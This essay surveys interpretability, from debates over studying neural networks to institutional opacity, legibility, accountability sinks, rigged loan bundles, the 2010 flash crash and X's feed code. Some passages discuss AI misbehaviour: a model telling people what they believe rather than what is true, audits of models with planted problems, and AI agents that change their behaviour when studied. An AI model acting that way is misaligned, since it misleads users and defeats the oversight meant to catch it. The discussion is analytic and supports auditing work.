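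One argument for continuing is that the most important discoveries are hard to justify in advance. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical effects of their theories before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Google DeepMind accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do because they enjoy it. The examples of Newton and Darwin are selective, since people rarely remember the undirected research that led nowhere.

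*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a more specific objection. If researchers always have to beat simpler methods on a measurable task, the projects that continue will be the ones that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand a model. This is a real risk. The clock study would probably have failed such a test, because the network could already add. But without any outside task, researchers can easily fool themselves, as many did with saliency maps. Google DeepMind's rules partly address the objection, because a project can also pass by making a prediction about the model that could turn out false.

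Marks doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would be much more valuable than the vague kind, and thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, the vague kind should be useful already. He sees most of interpretability's value in cases where no data can isolate the part of a model's thinking that matters. For example, a model might have learned to give the answer it believes is correct, or the answer it thinks the human believes is correct. Whenever the human is right, the two answers are the same. If people can label only the questions they know the answers to, a probe trained on those labels could detect either one, and its accuracy wouldn't show which.

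Someone in the discussion asked whether this would happen, since researchers could put the same effort into making better data. On easy questions they could, by including examples where the user has mistaken beliefs. It would be harder on questions where no human knows the right answer, which are the ones where people will most want to rely on AI.

This is the best argument for studying how models work, because it involves a task that simple probes might be unable to do. But a researcher would need to understand only the part of the model that determines which of the two answers it gives, not the whole model. Supporters of full explanation have yet to show that any important safety task requires it.

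### Amodei's deadline

As of December 2026, interpretability can't yet reliably detect most model problems. In AuditBench, the best tool succeeded 58% of the time with ten guesses per run, and the tools that use activations did worse. Those results are from February and came from a small investigator model. Newer tools that describe activations in words look better, but Anthropic doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

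If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, Anthropic has another twelve months. Amodei also bet that within five to ten years, so by 2030 to 2035, interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. He worried that AI would advance too quickly for interpretability to catch up, and models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down are a reason to take that worry seriously.

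It will be hard to tell when anyone has reached the goal, because nobody has a list of all the problems a model could have, so nobody can say what "most" of them would be. A better test than the current benchmarks would include both models with planted problems and ordinary ones. It would also record what auditors said about real models before release, so that researchers could compare those reports with the problems found later.

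## The wider sense: understanding how institutions decide

In the wider sense, interpretability includes understanding how an institution reached a decision, even one made without a neural network. If a bank's five-person committee refuses an applicant a loan, she can ask how it decided, and the answer may be as hard to get as it would be if a neural network had made the decision.

Writers who use the word "interpretability" beyond its technical sense are usually still writing about a model. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (2025) combines machine learning with linguistic anthropology, but its subject is a conversation with a chatbot. Smart and Kasirzadeh bring in social structures, but only to explain a model's output. People discussing AI safety online have occasionally asked whether institutions would keep their "interpretability" if AI systems replaced the staff. Most of the literature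 on institutions instead uses other words, chiefly opacity, legibility and accountability, which differ in meaning. Everyone may understand a rule for which nobody is accountable, and a government that knows a great deal about its citizens can still be opaque to them.

### Opacity to whom, and when

Humphreys defined opacity with scientific computing in mind in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time t if X does not know at least one of its epistemically relevant elements at t. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of them. Computer simulations are Humphreys's main example, because their steps are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow.

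The definition also works for an office. Suppose one clerk at a benefits agency checks a claimant's income, another applies the rules, and a supervisor signs the refusal after reading a summary. The process is opaque to both the claimant and the supervisor. If the supervisor later reads the whole file and questions both clerks, it becomes opaque only to the claimant, although the agency works exactly as it did before. A description of the agency as opaque therefore needs to specify to whom and when. Humphreys noticed a parallel with research divided among so many people that none of them understands all of it, but thought that opacity in computing had very different sources.

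Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys's definition of opacity doesn't make clear which elements of a process are "epistemically relevant". Beisbart's examples are computations, but a loan committee raises the same difficulty. Anyone can know that the committee read the file, discussed it and voted. A finer description of the process would include every remark and private doubt. Nobody could know all of those, but they probably don't all matter. Beisbart prefers to treat opacity as a matter of degree, measured by how hard it is for people to know and understand why a method produces its outcomes. This suits institutions better, since hardly any are completely opaque or completely clear.

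The philosopher Eric Schliesser extended Humphreys's idea to courts and organisations in the June 2026 essay on Crooked Timber. In Schliesser's version, a process is opaque if the responsible decision-maker cannot survey, in good time, the steps that lead from a known input to a known and desirable output. One reader asked whether refrigerators and MRI machines are opaque too, since most people have no idea how they work. Schliesser replied that it depends on the circumstances, because opacity is relative to the responsible agent.

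Schliesser's restriction is sensible for someone who studies government, but it leaves out applicants who are refused. If a bank's managers understand every step of their process but tell customers nothing, the process is opaque to those customers under Humphreys's definition, which can be applied to any person, but not under Schliesser's.

Schliesser traces the problem to Rousseau. A ruler can't watch a whole country and so appoints officials. Watching the officials requires inspectors and registers, which need supervision in turn. Schliesser's earlier post *On How the Division of Intellectual Labor Becomes Self-Undermining* describes each layer as a remedy for one kind of ignorance that creates another. Courts, for example, settle disputed facts such as which property deed is valid, but parts of the legal process are themselves opaque. Schliesser expects language models to worsen the problem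 as organisations use them to replace steps that people could follow.

Dividing work doesn't always make it opaque. In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, Schliesser recalls the mathematical tables that teams of human calculators produced during the French Revolution. Each calculator needed to understand only one step, but an expert mathematician could in principle check all of them. A benefits agency could work similarly if someone designed its steps to be checkable and paid people to check them. Schliesser accepts that much of the ignorance in divided work comes from weighing the cost of surveillance against its benefits.

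A reader of the Crooked Timber essay made the good objection that a ruler can always send an auditor afterwards to find out why a bureaucracy acted as it did. Witnesses may lie or forget, but the reasons remain discoverable in principle. The objection shows that a bureaucracy is rarely opaque in Humphreys's essential sense. It doesn't refute Schliesser, because his definition requires the survey to be timely, and an audit two years later doesn't help a minister who has to decide today. A late answer may still help the refused applicant, who can appeal.

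### Legibility

The political scientist James C. Scott popularized the term "legibility" in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He describes how states simplify and rearrange what they govern so that officials can record, compare and tax it.

The book begins with forestry in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield. Old mixed forests were hard to count, so foresters drew up tables based on a standard tree. They then began to replant the forests to match the tables, with one species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows of the same age and with the undergrowth cleared. Officials could now estimate the yield without leaving the office. The first generation of trees grew well, partly because it lived off the soil that the old forest had built up, but later generations did worse. The tables had left out the insects, fungi, dead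 wood and variety of plants that kept the soil healthy. They had also left out the grazing, firewood and medicinal plants that villagers lost when the forests were replanted.

Foresters damaged the forest by removing what their table omitted, such as fungi. The omission alone would have done no harm. Similarly, a credit file necessarily leaves out most of a person's life, but it starts to change that life when people take out loans they don't need in order to have something in the file.

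Scott's other famous example is the surname. Villagers can manage without fixed surnames because they know each other, but a distant tax office needs them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) retells how Spanish colonial administrators in the Philippines distributed catalogues of approved surnames, arranged by letter and province, so that any clerk could tell from a person's surname where they came from. States that wanted to tax and conscript individuals first had to name and count them. The paper proposes a corporate form for AI agents, the "A-corp", for a similar reason. After an accident, a court needs to establish which AI was responsible.

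In both of Scott's examples, the state does the reading, so legibility can increase without anyone outside the government understanding it any better. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) uses "scrutability" for roughly the reverse, how well outsiders can understand the government. A refused applicant is in a similar position to Scott's villagers. Her standard-format file makes her highly legible to the bank, which is barely scrutable to her.

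Simplification can also be useful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* argues that markets, bureaucracies and democracies all work by reducing complicated situations to rough summaries, and that large-scale coordination is impossible without them. A tax office could not do its job if it had to consider every detail of each person's life. It could also be less fair, because officials with that much discretion could favour their friends. Scott's forests are weaker evidence against keeping records than against remaking a place to fit them.

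### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) separates three sources of opacity in machine learning. Organisations may keep an algorithm secret, people may lack the technical skill to read it, or it may work in a way that doesn't fit human reasoning even for experts. Schliesser complains that Burrell never defines opacity itself, but counts the last kind as a variant of Humphreys's. Public agencies have versions of all three:

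- *Secrecy.* An army that uses AI against an enemy can't publish how it chooses targets. An outsider might understand the method perfectly well if the army disclosed it.
- *Lack of expertise.* In the 1984 *Chevron* case, the US Supreme Court had to review how the Environmental Protection Agency regulated emissions. According to Caputo, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during the deliberations that when he got confused, "I go with the agency." Nobody was hiding the arguments from him.
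- *Complexity.* The same agency's recent revision of the US limit on fine particles in the air took three years and changed one number. Officials had to process 700,000 comments, and the published explanation ran to 200 pages, although the law asks for a "concise" statement.

Each source of opacity needs its own remedy. Disclosure would help with the army, but it would not have helped Stevens, who needed an adviser. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a similar division by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, in which governments and judges can overcome one kind of opacity by using experts, but not the kind inherent in some deep learning. An expert in air pollution could explain the science behind the particle limit, but would still need a very long time to say how 700,000 comments affected it. Alvarado argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021) that some opacity in computing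 doesn't come from anyone's limitations, so a more skilled observer wouldn't remove it.

For public agencies, however, complexity is at least partly a choice. Caputo argues that American administrative law has struggled with the same problem since 1887, when Congress created a commission of experts to regulate the railways. Governments need expertise to deal with new technology, but expertise makes their decisions harder for courts, legislators and the public to follow. Courts and Congress responded by requiring records, stated reasons and public comment. Each requirement made particular decisions easier to review, but together they made the whole system harder to understand. Lawmakers can't simplify the chemistry of air pollution, but they could remove some of these requirements. Decisions would then be simpler, but people would have less opportunity to object to them.

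Caputo also separates knowing the reasons for a decision from knowing who is responsible for it, since an outsider can know one without the other. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could no longer protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo thinks this makes it easier for the public to see who is responsible, because more now depends on the president. But it doesn't help anyone understand an emissions model, and Caputo expects the Court's general direction to leave the government with less expertise.

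### When nobody can answer for a decision

Conversely, everyone may know why a decision came out as it did, while nobody can answer for it. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the writer Dan Davies calls an arrangement that produces this result an "accountability sink". He describes how organisations hand decisions to a rule or procedure in a way that cuts the link between the people affected and anyone who could change the outcome.

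In one of Davies's cases, 440 squirrels arrived at Schiphol airport in Amsterdam in 1999 without the right papers. Staff at the airline KLM killed them in a shredder. The Dutch agriculture ministry had instructed the airline to send such animals back or destroy them, and sending them back had proved impractical. This explanation is short and complete, so the process was not opaque in Humphreys's sense.

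Finding someone to hold responsible is much harder. The workers could say they had followed an instruction they had no power to change. The officials who had written the general policy on animals without papers could say they had never decided to shred 440 squirrels. The airline's managers could say the ministry was responsible. Each reply is reasonable on its own. A person who objected at the airport would have reached only the workers, who were the least able to do anything, and had no way to reach the people who could have made an exception in time.

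Delegation alone doesn't create a sink. In a review of the book, DeLong (2024) explains that delegation keeps an organisation's work manageable. A thermostat, for example, means nobody has to check the temperature in a squirrel cage every minute. But the organisation also needs strong feedback, so that the most important signals from outside reach someone who can act in time. By that standard, the fault at Schiphol was that the staff had no quick way to tell the rule's makers it was about to produce something absurd, rather than that they had a rule at all.

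A rule that clerks can't bend also protects them from bribery and threats, and it protects claimants from clerks who dislike them. Letting clerks use their own judgement would weaken these protections. A safer remedy for a sink would be to keep the rule and give the clerk a named superior who can suspend it and has to defend the result.

AI makes it easier to create an accountability sink by accident. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that a bureaucracy can have democratic legitimacy if all the moral agents in it, meaning the humans, are answerable to elected officials. An AI agent can do an official's work, but in this framework it has no moral status, so a human must keep the official's responsibility. If an agency replaces a clerk with software and doesn't decide who that human is, claimants have no one to argue with.

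### Whether the powerful owe an explanation

It is one thing to say that people would like to understand a decision and another to say that they have a right to. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern owe the public an explanation. Lazar is mainly concerned with governments and companies that govern by means of computers, but most of the argument applies to power of any kind. It has four premises:

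1. Power over other people is suspect even when its holders use it well. It exposes people to wrongful interference, puts them below those who hold it, and reduces their collective control over their society.
2. Good results don't fully answer this worry. The powerful also have to stay within set limits and fair procedures, and they need the right to hold power in the first place.
3. When someone governs and the stakes are high, these conditions are met only if the governed can find out whether they are met.
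4. The governed can find this out only if those in power can explain how they made their decisions and who made them.

It follows that the powerful must be able to give such an explanation on request, in terms a reasonably competent citizen could follow, though they needn't explain every decision in advance. They owe it mainly to the political community as a whole, and not just to the person a decision affects.

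The argument depends most on premise 3. Lazar supports it with the example of a town that appoints 100 litter constables by computer, in secret, and keeps no record of whom it chose. When one of them orders a resident to pick up some litter, the resident can't tell whether the constable is real or an impostor, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority. The example is convincing about *who* may give orders, but a badge would solve that problem without explaining any of a constable's decisions. The case for explanation rests more on the limits and procedures in premise 2, because nobody can tell from a badge, or from the outcome, whether a constable fined one resident and let another off for the same offence.

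Lazar wants a non-technical explanation that covers which rules and evidence the decision-makers used, whether they treated similar cases alike, how easily the result could have been different, and who was responsible. Australia's Robodebt scandal, in which an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits, shows why this can be enough. The system averaged people's income over time. Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Her income averages 500 dollars a week over the year, so the system treats her as having earned 500 dollars in weeks when she earned nothing, and sends her a bill. Anyone who knows this rule can see what is wrong with it without looking at any code.

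Lazar argues that explanation matters more in government decisions than in medicine. A patient would take a treatment that doctors can't explain over one they can if it worked better, which suggests that accuracy matters more than explanation. Lazar replies that medicine is a special case, because trials can show whether a treatment works, patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same result. Government decisions often meet none of these conditions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because software predicts another offence, nobody will ever know whether the defendant would have committed one if released.

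This is a good reply for decisions about jail and welfare debts. It is weaker where an agency can measure its results, as in flood forecasting or restaurant inspection, because the public might reasonably accept less explanation there in return for fewer mistakes. Lazar would answer that a wise dictator is still a dictator, but a flood forecaster who publishes a record of past forecasts is very different from a dictator, even if people don't understand the forecasting method.

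Another objection is that people can't really explain their own decisions either, and often make up reasons afterwards. Lazar thinks this is too pessimistic and also misses the point. An official can show which procedure and evidence the office used without accurately describing his or her own thinking.

Lazar's treatment of secrecy is less satisfying. Some explanations would help people cheat, and an army's explanations would help the enemy. Lazar suggests giving these to elected representatives in a secure setting. That may well be the best available compromise, but citizens would then have to take their representatives' word that the army had acted properly, whereas Premise 3 seemed to imply that they could find out for themselves.

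### Decisions spread over people and AI agents

Davies and Lazar both assume that somebody can reconstruct what happened, which is harder when several AI agents and people each contribute part of a decision. Tallam (2026), in *The Khipu Problem*, proposes "institutional legibility" as a standard for such cases. A khipu is an Inca record made of knotted cords. Many survive, but the institution that made them readable does not. Tallam fears that an organisation could likewise keep every log of a decision involving AI and still be unable to say what the logs mean as a whole.

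The unit that Tallam wants organisations to preserve is an "episode", a stretch of coordinated activity that leads to one important outcome:

$$e = \langle i, q, a, b, s, \rho, o, T \rangle$$

For a refused loan, $i$ identifies the episode, $q$ is the person or body that asked for the decision, and $a$ is the chain of authority behind it. The boundaries in force, $b$, include which customer records the agents were allowed to open. The evidence, $s$, is divided into what the agents used, what they could have used but didn't, and what they couldn't reach. The record of which software ran is $\rho$, the refusal is $o$, and the surviving logs and documents are $T$. The episode is legible to an institution if a reader there can recover the first seven items from $T$ without relying on the memory of someone who was present.

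Tallam separates this from interpretability and explainability. A system can be partly explainable and still illegible to the institution, for example if it gives a persuasive reason for refusing the loan but doesn't record whose approval made the refusal valid. Someone could trace the computation behind every word an agent wrote and still not know whether the bank had authorised that agent to refuse anybody. A bank could also document all seven items perfectly while nobody understood how its model scored the applicant.

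Tallam also distinguishes three ways in which the evidence can fall short, because each calls for a different response. The loan examples here are invented:

| Problem | At the applicant's appeal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The file should contain an income report, but doesn't | Find it, or be less confident |
| Ambiguous evidence | A loan officer opened the case, but it is unclear whether she changed anything | Review the case, or let the parties contest it |
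| Structurally unreadable evidence | There are thousands of log entries, and nobody can tell which belong to this decision | Don't treat the decision as settled |

The last row is the most useful part of the proposal. An organisation with too many records may not notice the problem, and collecting more could make it worse. Tallam wants systems to block certain important actions if they can't produce a readable record of them, and to write the record for outsiders who don't know how the system works, such as a court or the person affected.

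So far this is an argument and a list of design requirements, untested in a real organisation. The definition is also all or nothing, although Tallam accepts that not every reader will recover everything equally well. A complete record doesn't prevent an accountability sink either. Suppose the log shows that a loan officer approved a refusal, along with 400 others that afternoon, by clicking a single button. The chain of authority is readable, but the officer still can't tell the applicant why the bank turned her down.

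## The wider sense in finance and in the media

In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale criticises three industries for collecting detailed records about other people while keeping their own methods secret. These are the credit bureaus and data brokers that score people's reputations, the search engines that decide what people find, and the financial firms that decide where money goes. Pasquale uses "black box" to mean both a recording device, like the one in an aeroplane, and a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without knowing how it turns one into the other.

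Pasquale calls opacity "remediable incomprehensibility" and describes three ways firms produce it. They can lock information away, use trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements to stop people revealing it, or bury it under so much other material that nobody finds it. He doesn't think publication is enough, because a firm that has to disclose its methods can make them more complicated. He also wants regulators and auditors to see information that the public can't.

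The claim that opacity is "remediable" can be tested. If secrecy is its main cause, disclosure should make the results understandable. There have been at least partial disclosures in both finance and the media.

### A trap in full view

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a sale in which the seller publishes the contents of every product, but the buyers still can't tell whether the seller has rigged them.

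The starting point is what economists call the lemons problem. In a shorter article of the same title (2011), the group explains it with used cars. A working car is worth 1,000 dollars, one car in five is worthless, and only the owners know which cars work. The average car is worth 800 dollars, but the owner of a working one won't sell at that price. The working cars leave the market, and buyers who realise this stop buying.

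Banks that sell loans have the same problem, and economists had shown that bundling can reduce it. The bank pools many loans into a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, and sells the safer part, which loses money only if unusually many borrowers default. The buyer then has less reason to care which loans are bad. That argument applies to a bank that sells one bundle. Arora and colleagues asked what happens when a bank sells many bundles and can choose which loans go into each.

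In their model, the bank sorts its loans into classes, such as mortgages in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. A loan from a good class defaults half the time, and a loan from a bad class always defaults. Half is far too high for real mortgages, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Only the bank knows which classes are bad. Each bundle takes its loans from different classes and pays a fixed sum, or nothing if defaults pass a threshold.

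As an invented example, suppose a bundle holds 10,000 loans and fails if more than 5,150 default:

| Bad loans in the bundle | Expected defaults | Chance that it pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.13% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 2.2% |
| 300 | 5,150 | 50% |
| 600 | 5,300 | 99.9% |

The chance of failure rises much faster than the number of bad loans, so the seller gains by concentrating them. Three bundles with 100 bad loans each produce 0.07 failures on average. Putting all 300 in one bundle raises the average to 0.5. The seller keeps whatever the loans earn beyond what the bundles pay out, and so profits from every failure.

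### Looking for the trap

The buyers can draw the portfolio as a graph, with a dot for each class and each bundle, and a line wherever a bundle contains a loan from a class. If the bank assigned the loans at random, the lines are spread evenly, apart from chance variation. If it rigged some bundles, too many lines connect those bundles to the bad classes, forming what computer scientists call a planted dense subgraph.

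Suppose there are 1,000 bundles and 100,000 classes, of which 1,000 are bad. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible set of 1,000 classes to see whether any group of bundles uses it too heavily. A random portfolio almost never contains such a set, so this check would show whether someone had planted one. No real buyer could check them all, because the number of possible sets has more than 2,400 digits.

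A less demanding test is to compare bundles in pairs. Two honest bundles share about 1,000 classes, give or take 30. Two bundles with 600 bad loans each would share about 1,250, which is easy to spot. With 300 bad loans each, they would share about 1,040, which is close to normal variation even though each bundle fails half the time.

Better tests add up the small excess over many pairs, which limits how many bundles the seller can rig. Write $N$ for the number of classes, $M$ for the number of bundles and $D$ for the loans in each, and suppose the seller puts $d$ bad loans, drawn from $n$ bad classes, into each of $m$ rigged bundles. One condition for staying hidden is

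$$\left(\frac{m d^2}{n}\right)^2 \ll \frac{M D^2}{N}$$

The planted dense subgraph assumption is that, under this and a few similar conditions, no feasible algorithm can tell a rigged portfolio from a random one noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is feasible here if its running time grows only as a power of the portfolio's size, not exponentially.

With the numbers above, $m$ has to be well below 11, ignoring the constants that such conditions leave out. The seller could therefore hide only a handful of rigged bundles in a market of 1,000. The assumption is about very large markets. For one of their results, Arora and colleagues choose proportions under which bundles of 1,000 loans would require ten billion classes. They concede that this style of analysis makes their numbers hard to compare with real products.

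### What the trap costs

Arora and colleagues measure the harm by how much the expected payout falls when the portfolio goes from no bad classes to the largest number the buyers think possible, with the seller placing the bad loans as profitably as it can. If $n$ is the number of bad classes that buyers expect, the approximate costs are:

| What the bank sells | Buyers with unlimited computing power | Real buyers |
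|---|---|---|
| Separate loans | $n$ | $n$ |
| Bundles that pay everything or nothing | $nN/(M\sqrt{D})$ | $n\sqrt{N/M}$ |
| Bundles whose payout falls gradually past the threshold | $nN/(MD)$ | $n\sqrt{N/(MD)}$ |
| An all-or-nothing bundle of all-or-nothing bundles | Almost 0 | $N/4$ |

In the second row, bundling makes the problem worse if there are far more classes than bundles, because real buyers lose more than they would on separate loans. The third row is closer to an ordinary CDO and less alarming. If the bank holds 100 loans of each class, the cost is about $n/100$ for the unlimited buyer and $n/10$ for the real one. The real buyer loses ten times as much as the unlimited buyer, but a tenth of what they would lose on separate loans.

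Honest sellers lose money too, because buyers who can't rule out a trap will assume there is one. In one worked example, a bank loses 6.2% of its portfolio's maximum value if it sells the loans separately, 2.3% if it sells bundles to buyers with unlimited computing power, and 8.5% if it sells them to real buyers, whose computing power is limited. It would lose 9% if it sold nothing.

In the simplest model, buyers can find the bad classes after the loans default, because every loan in those classes fails. This stops working if the default rates of good and bad classes overlap, say 20–80% for good ones and 50–80% for bad ones. Buyers might then know that they had lost money but be unable to show that anyone rigged the bundles. Arora and colleagues prove this only for a slightly different model.

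They also mention a simple precaution in which a trusted public authority supplies the random numbers that assign loans to bundles. Nobody would then need to search the finished portfolio for traps, though a bank with other constraints on its bundles might not be able to follow the random assignment exactly.

### Whether the assumption still stands

Princeton CITP's blog post on the research, *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, says that finding the trap is NP-complete, a label for problems that are hard in the worst case. Boaz Barak, one of the researchers, corrected this in the comments, saying that the result needs the stronger assumption that the problem is hard for typical random portfolios. He also agreed that the researchers hadn't studied the derivatives banks actually sold.

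As of November 2026, nobody had proved or refuted the assumption. Much of the support comes from the "low-degree" method, which checks whether any test built from counts of small patterns in the graph could detect the patch. Chen and Li (2026), in *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection*, list planted dense subgraph among the problems for which this method has correctly predicted where efficient algorithms stop working. They also report that recent counterexamples refute the general conjecture behind the method. These counterexamples use specially built patterns, such as error-correcting codes, so they don't refute this assumption, but they make the method weaker evidence for it. *Detection of Dense Subhypergraphs by Low-Degree Polynomials* (2023) supports the assumption for ordinary graphs, but the graph of loans and bundles has two separate sides.

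Detecting a patch can also be easier than locating it, according to *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025). A buyer who detects a patch can refuse to buy without locating it, but a court would probably want to know which bundles the seller had rigged.

Confidence in such assumptions in general should be lower than it was a year ago. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. That hypothesis was a different and much more famous assumption about which problems take exponential time, and refuting it doesn't provide a way to find planted patches.

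There is no evidence that a bank ever planted a trap of this kind. In the best-known scandal, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that Goldman Sachs had let an investor who was betting against mortgages help choose those in a product called Abacus. Two banks that bought it lost almost a billion dollars. They hadn't known how Goldman chose the mortgages, and Pasquale's remedies are well suited to ordinary secrecy of this kind. The mathematical result shows that disclosure can fail, but it isn't evidence that this happened in the 2008 crisis.

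### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. A few shares briefly traded at a cent, and others at 100,000 dollars.

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published their explanation, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, at the end of September. They had the exchange's record of every trade in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, with the time and the account on each side. There was no single record like this for shares, so the agencies combined data from many exchanges and interviewed trading firms.

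According to the report, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, at 2:32 p.m. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, largely to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The program used trading volume to measure how much the market could absorb, so it sold faster. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

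Each step in this account is easy to follow, but others who looked at the same trades weren't convinced. The exchange's owner, CME, pointed out that the fund's orders made up less than 9% of the volume while it was selling. The fund had sold a little under half of its contracts by the time the price hit bottom, and it sold the rest during the recovery.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, identified 16 high-frequency traders among more than 15,000 accounts in the account-level records. These 16 traded much the same way during the crash as before it, which suggests they didn't set it off, although their ordinary behaviour could still have made it worse. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) put more weight on a broken link between markets. Traders normally keep the E-Mini and a fund that tracks the same index at matching prices, but they stopped doing so shortly before the worst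 of the fall. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) thought a measure of one-sided trading had given a warning beforehand, but Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) recalculated it and found that it peaked only after the crash.

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The government said that his program kept large sell orders a little above the market price for more than two hours on the day of the crash, and that these made up at least a fifth of the visible sell orders in the E-Mini. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

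The regulators' 2010 report doesn't mention him. A complete record of trades wouldn't have revealed the scheme, because he never meant his large orders to become trades. A record of orders and cancellations contains them, but many honest traders also cancel most of their orders. To show his intent, prosecutors used emails in which he asked programmers for software that would keep his orders from being filled.

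His guilty plea left open whether he had helped cause the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) reconstructed the order book and judged that his spoofing was very unlikely to have been the cause. They mainly blamed the fund's large sale in an already unsettled market.

The records ruled out early rumours of a mistyped order and established who sold what and when. They couldn't show what would have happened without the fund's program or without Sarao, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of them. The SEC responded in 2012 with a rule requiring a consolidated record of orders as well as trades, but the rule covers shares and options, not futures such as the E-Mini, which both the fund and Sarao were trading.

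### Trust in other people's understanding

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), Markus Brunnermeier, the economist in the group that studied rigged bundles, asks what happens when one party acts on concepts that the other doesn't have. In the earlier study, the seller and the buyers described the world in the same terms, but the seller knew something that the buyers didn't.

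He begins by observing that hardly anyone understands all of banking, medicine and engineering, so people rely on experts, and on institutions that certify experts and punish bad ones. On his definition, a group understands something if its members' partial knowledge adds up to an answer and their trust in one another is justified. Trust is justified when each part has at least one member who understands it, and when institutions can judge performance, notice deviations and impose consequences.

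An answer counts as understood if more detail wouldn't change it. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and scientists didn't explain how it works until 1971, but the explanation didn't change how doctors prescribed it. So society already understood aspirin well enough for doctors to prescribe it, partly because its effects are stable and it doesn't adapt to the people testing it.

AI agents may adapt, and they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Brunnermeier calls understanding asymmetric when an agent can predict how people will respond but people's best account of the agent is systematically wrong. His example is the program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which expert commentators first took for a mistake. The asymmetry ended when they worked out why the move was good.

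In a market, this would make prices harder to interpret. Suppose the price of wheat rises and a baker concludes that the harvest was poor. The inference works only if the baker has a rough idea of why traders buy wheat. If most of the buyers are AI agents following patterns that nobody can state, the price may contain more information than before, but the baker can't work out what it is. Brunnermeier adds that human traders would be less willing to buy during a crash, because betting against a price movement requires some idea of what caused it.

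He recommends keeping a separate trading venue for people as a fallback, and replacing finely tuned rules with simple, strict ones that are harder to game. He is doubtful about requiring a person to approve large trades, because if the person can't understand the trade, the approval makes someone liable without giving anyone control.

Brunnermeier describes the paper as a working outline of an adverse scenario and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. The scenario requires an agent that is opaque to people but understands them well, since two trading programs that can't interpret each other are equally uninformed. It would also end if people could translate the agent's reasoning into their own terms, as the Go commentators eventually did.

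The argument may also make markets before AI look better understood than they were. The trading programs of May 2010 were simple by today's standards, and people had written their rules. Regulators, the exchange and academics each had part of the explanation, and they had a shared vocabulary and institutions for sharing what they knew, but that wasn't enough for them to agree on the cause, even years later. AI agents could make this problem much worse, particularly if they change their behaviour in response to whoever is studying them.

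### The code of a feed

A social media feed is another case where people ask for the box to be opened. Twitter, now X, did so on 31 March 2023, when it published much of the code that chooses posts for its "For You" page. The software gathered about 1,500 candidate posts for a user, and a neural network with some 48 million weights estimated how likely the user was to react to each in various ways. The score was a weighted sum:

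$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a\, P(a)$$

$P(a)$ is the estimated probability of action $a$, and $w_a$ is a multiplier the company chose. A few days later it published the multipliers, which included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for reporting the post.

In an invented example, a user has a 10% chance of liking one post and a 1% chance of replying to it, so it scores 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185. A more provocative post has a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.025 + 0.405 = 0.43. The second post ranks higher although the user is half as likely to like it, and the formula doesn't account for whether the reply is angry.

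But the company didn't publish the trained network or its data, so nobody outside could calculate $P(a)$ for a real user and post. To explain why one person saw one post, an outsider would also need that person's history and the other candidate posts at that moment.

In January 2026, X published the code of a new ranking system. A transformer based on Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI, now predicts a user's reactions from their past activity. According to the documentation, engineers removed every hand-written feature. X left out the multipliers this time. Even with them, the release would have explained less than the 2023 code because more of the ranking now happens inside a trained network, and the published files describe only how X built that network, not what it learned.

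### Testing a feed from outside

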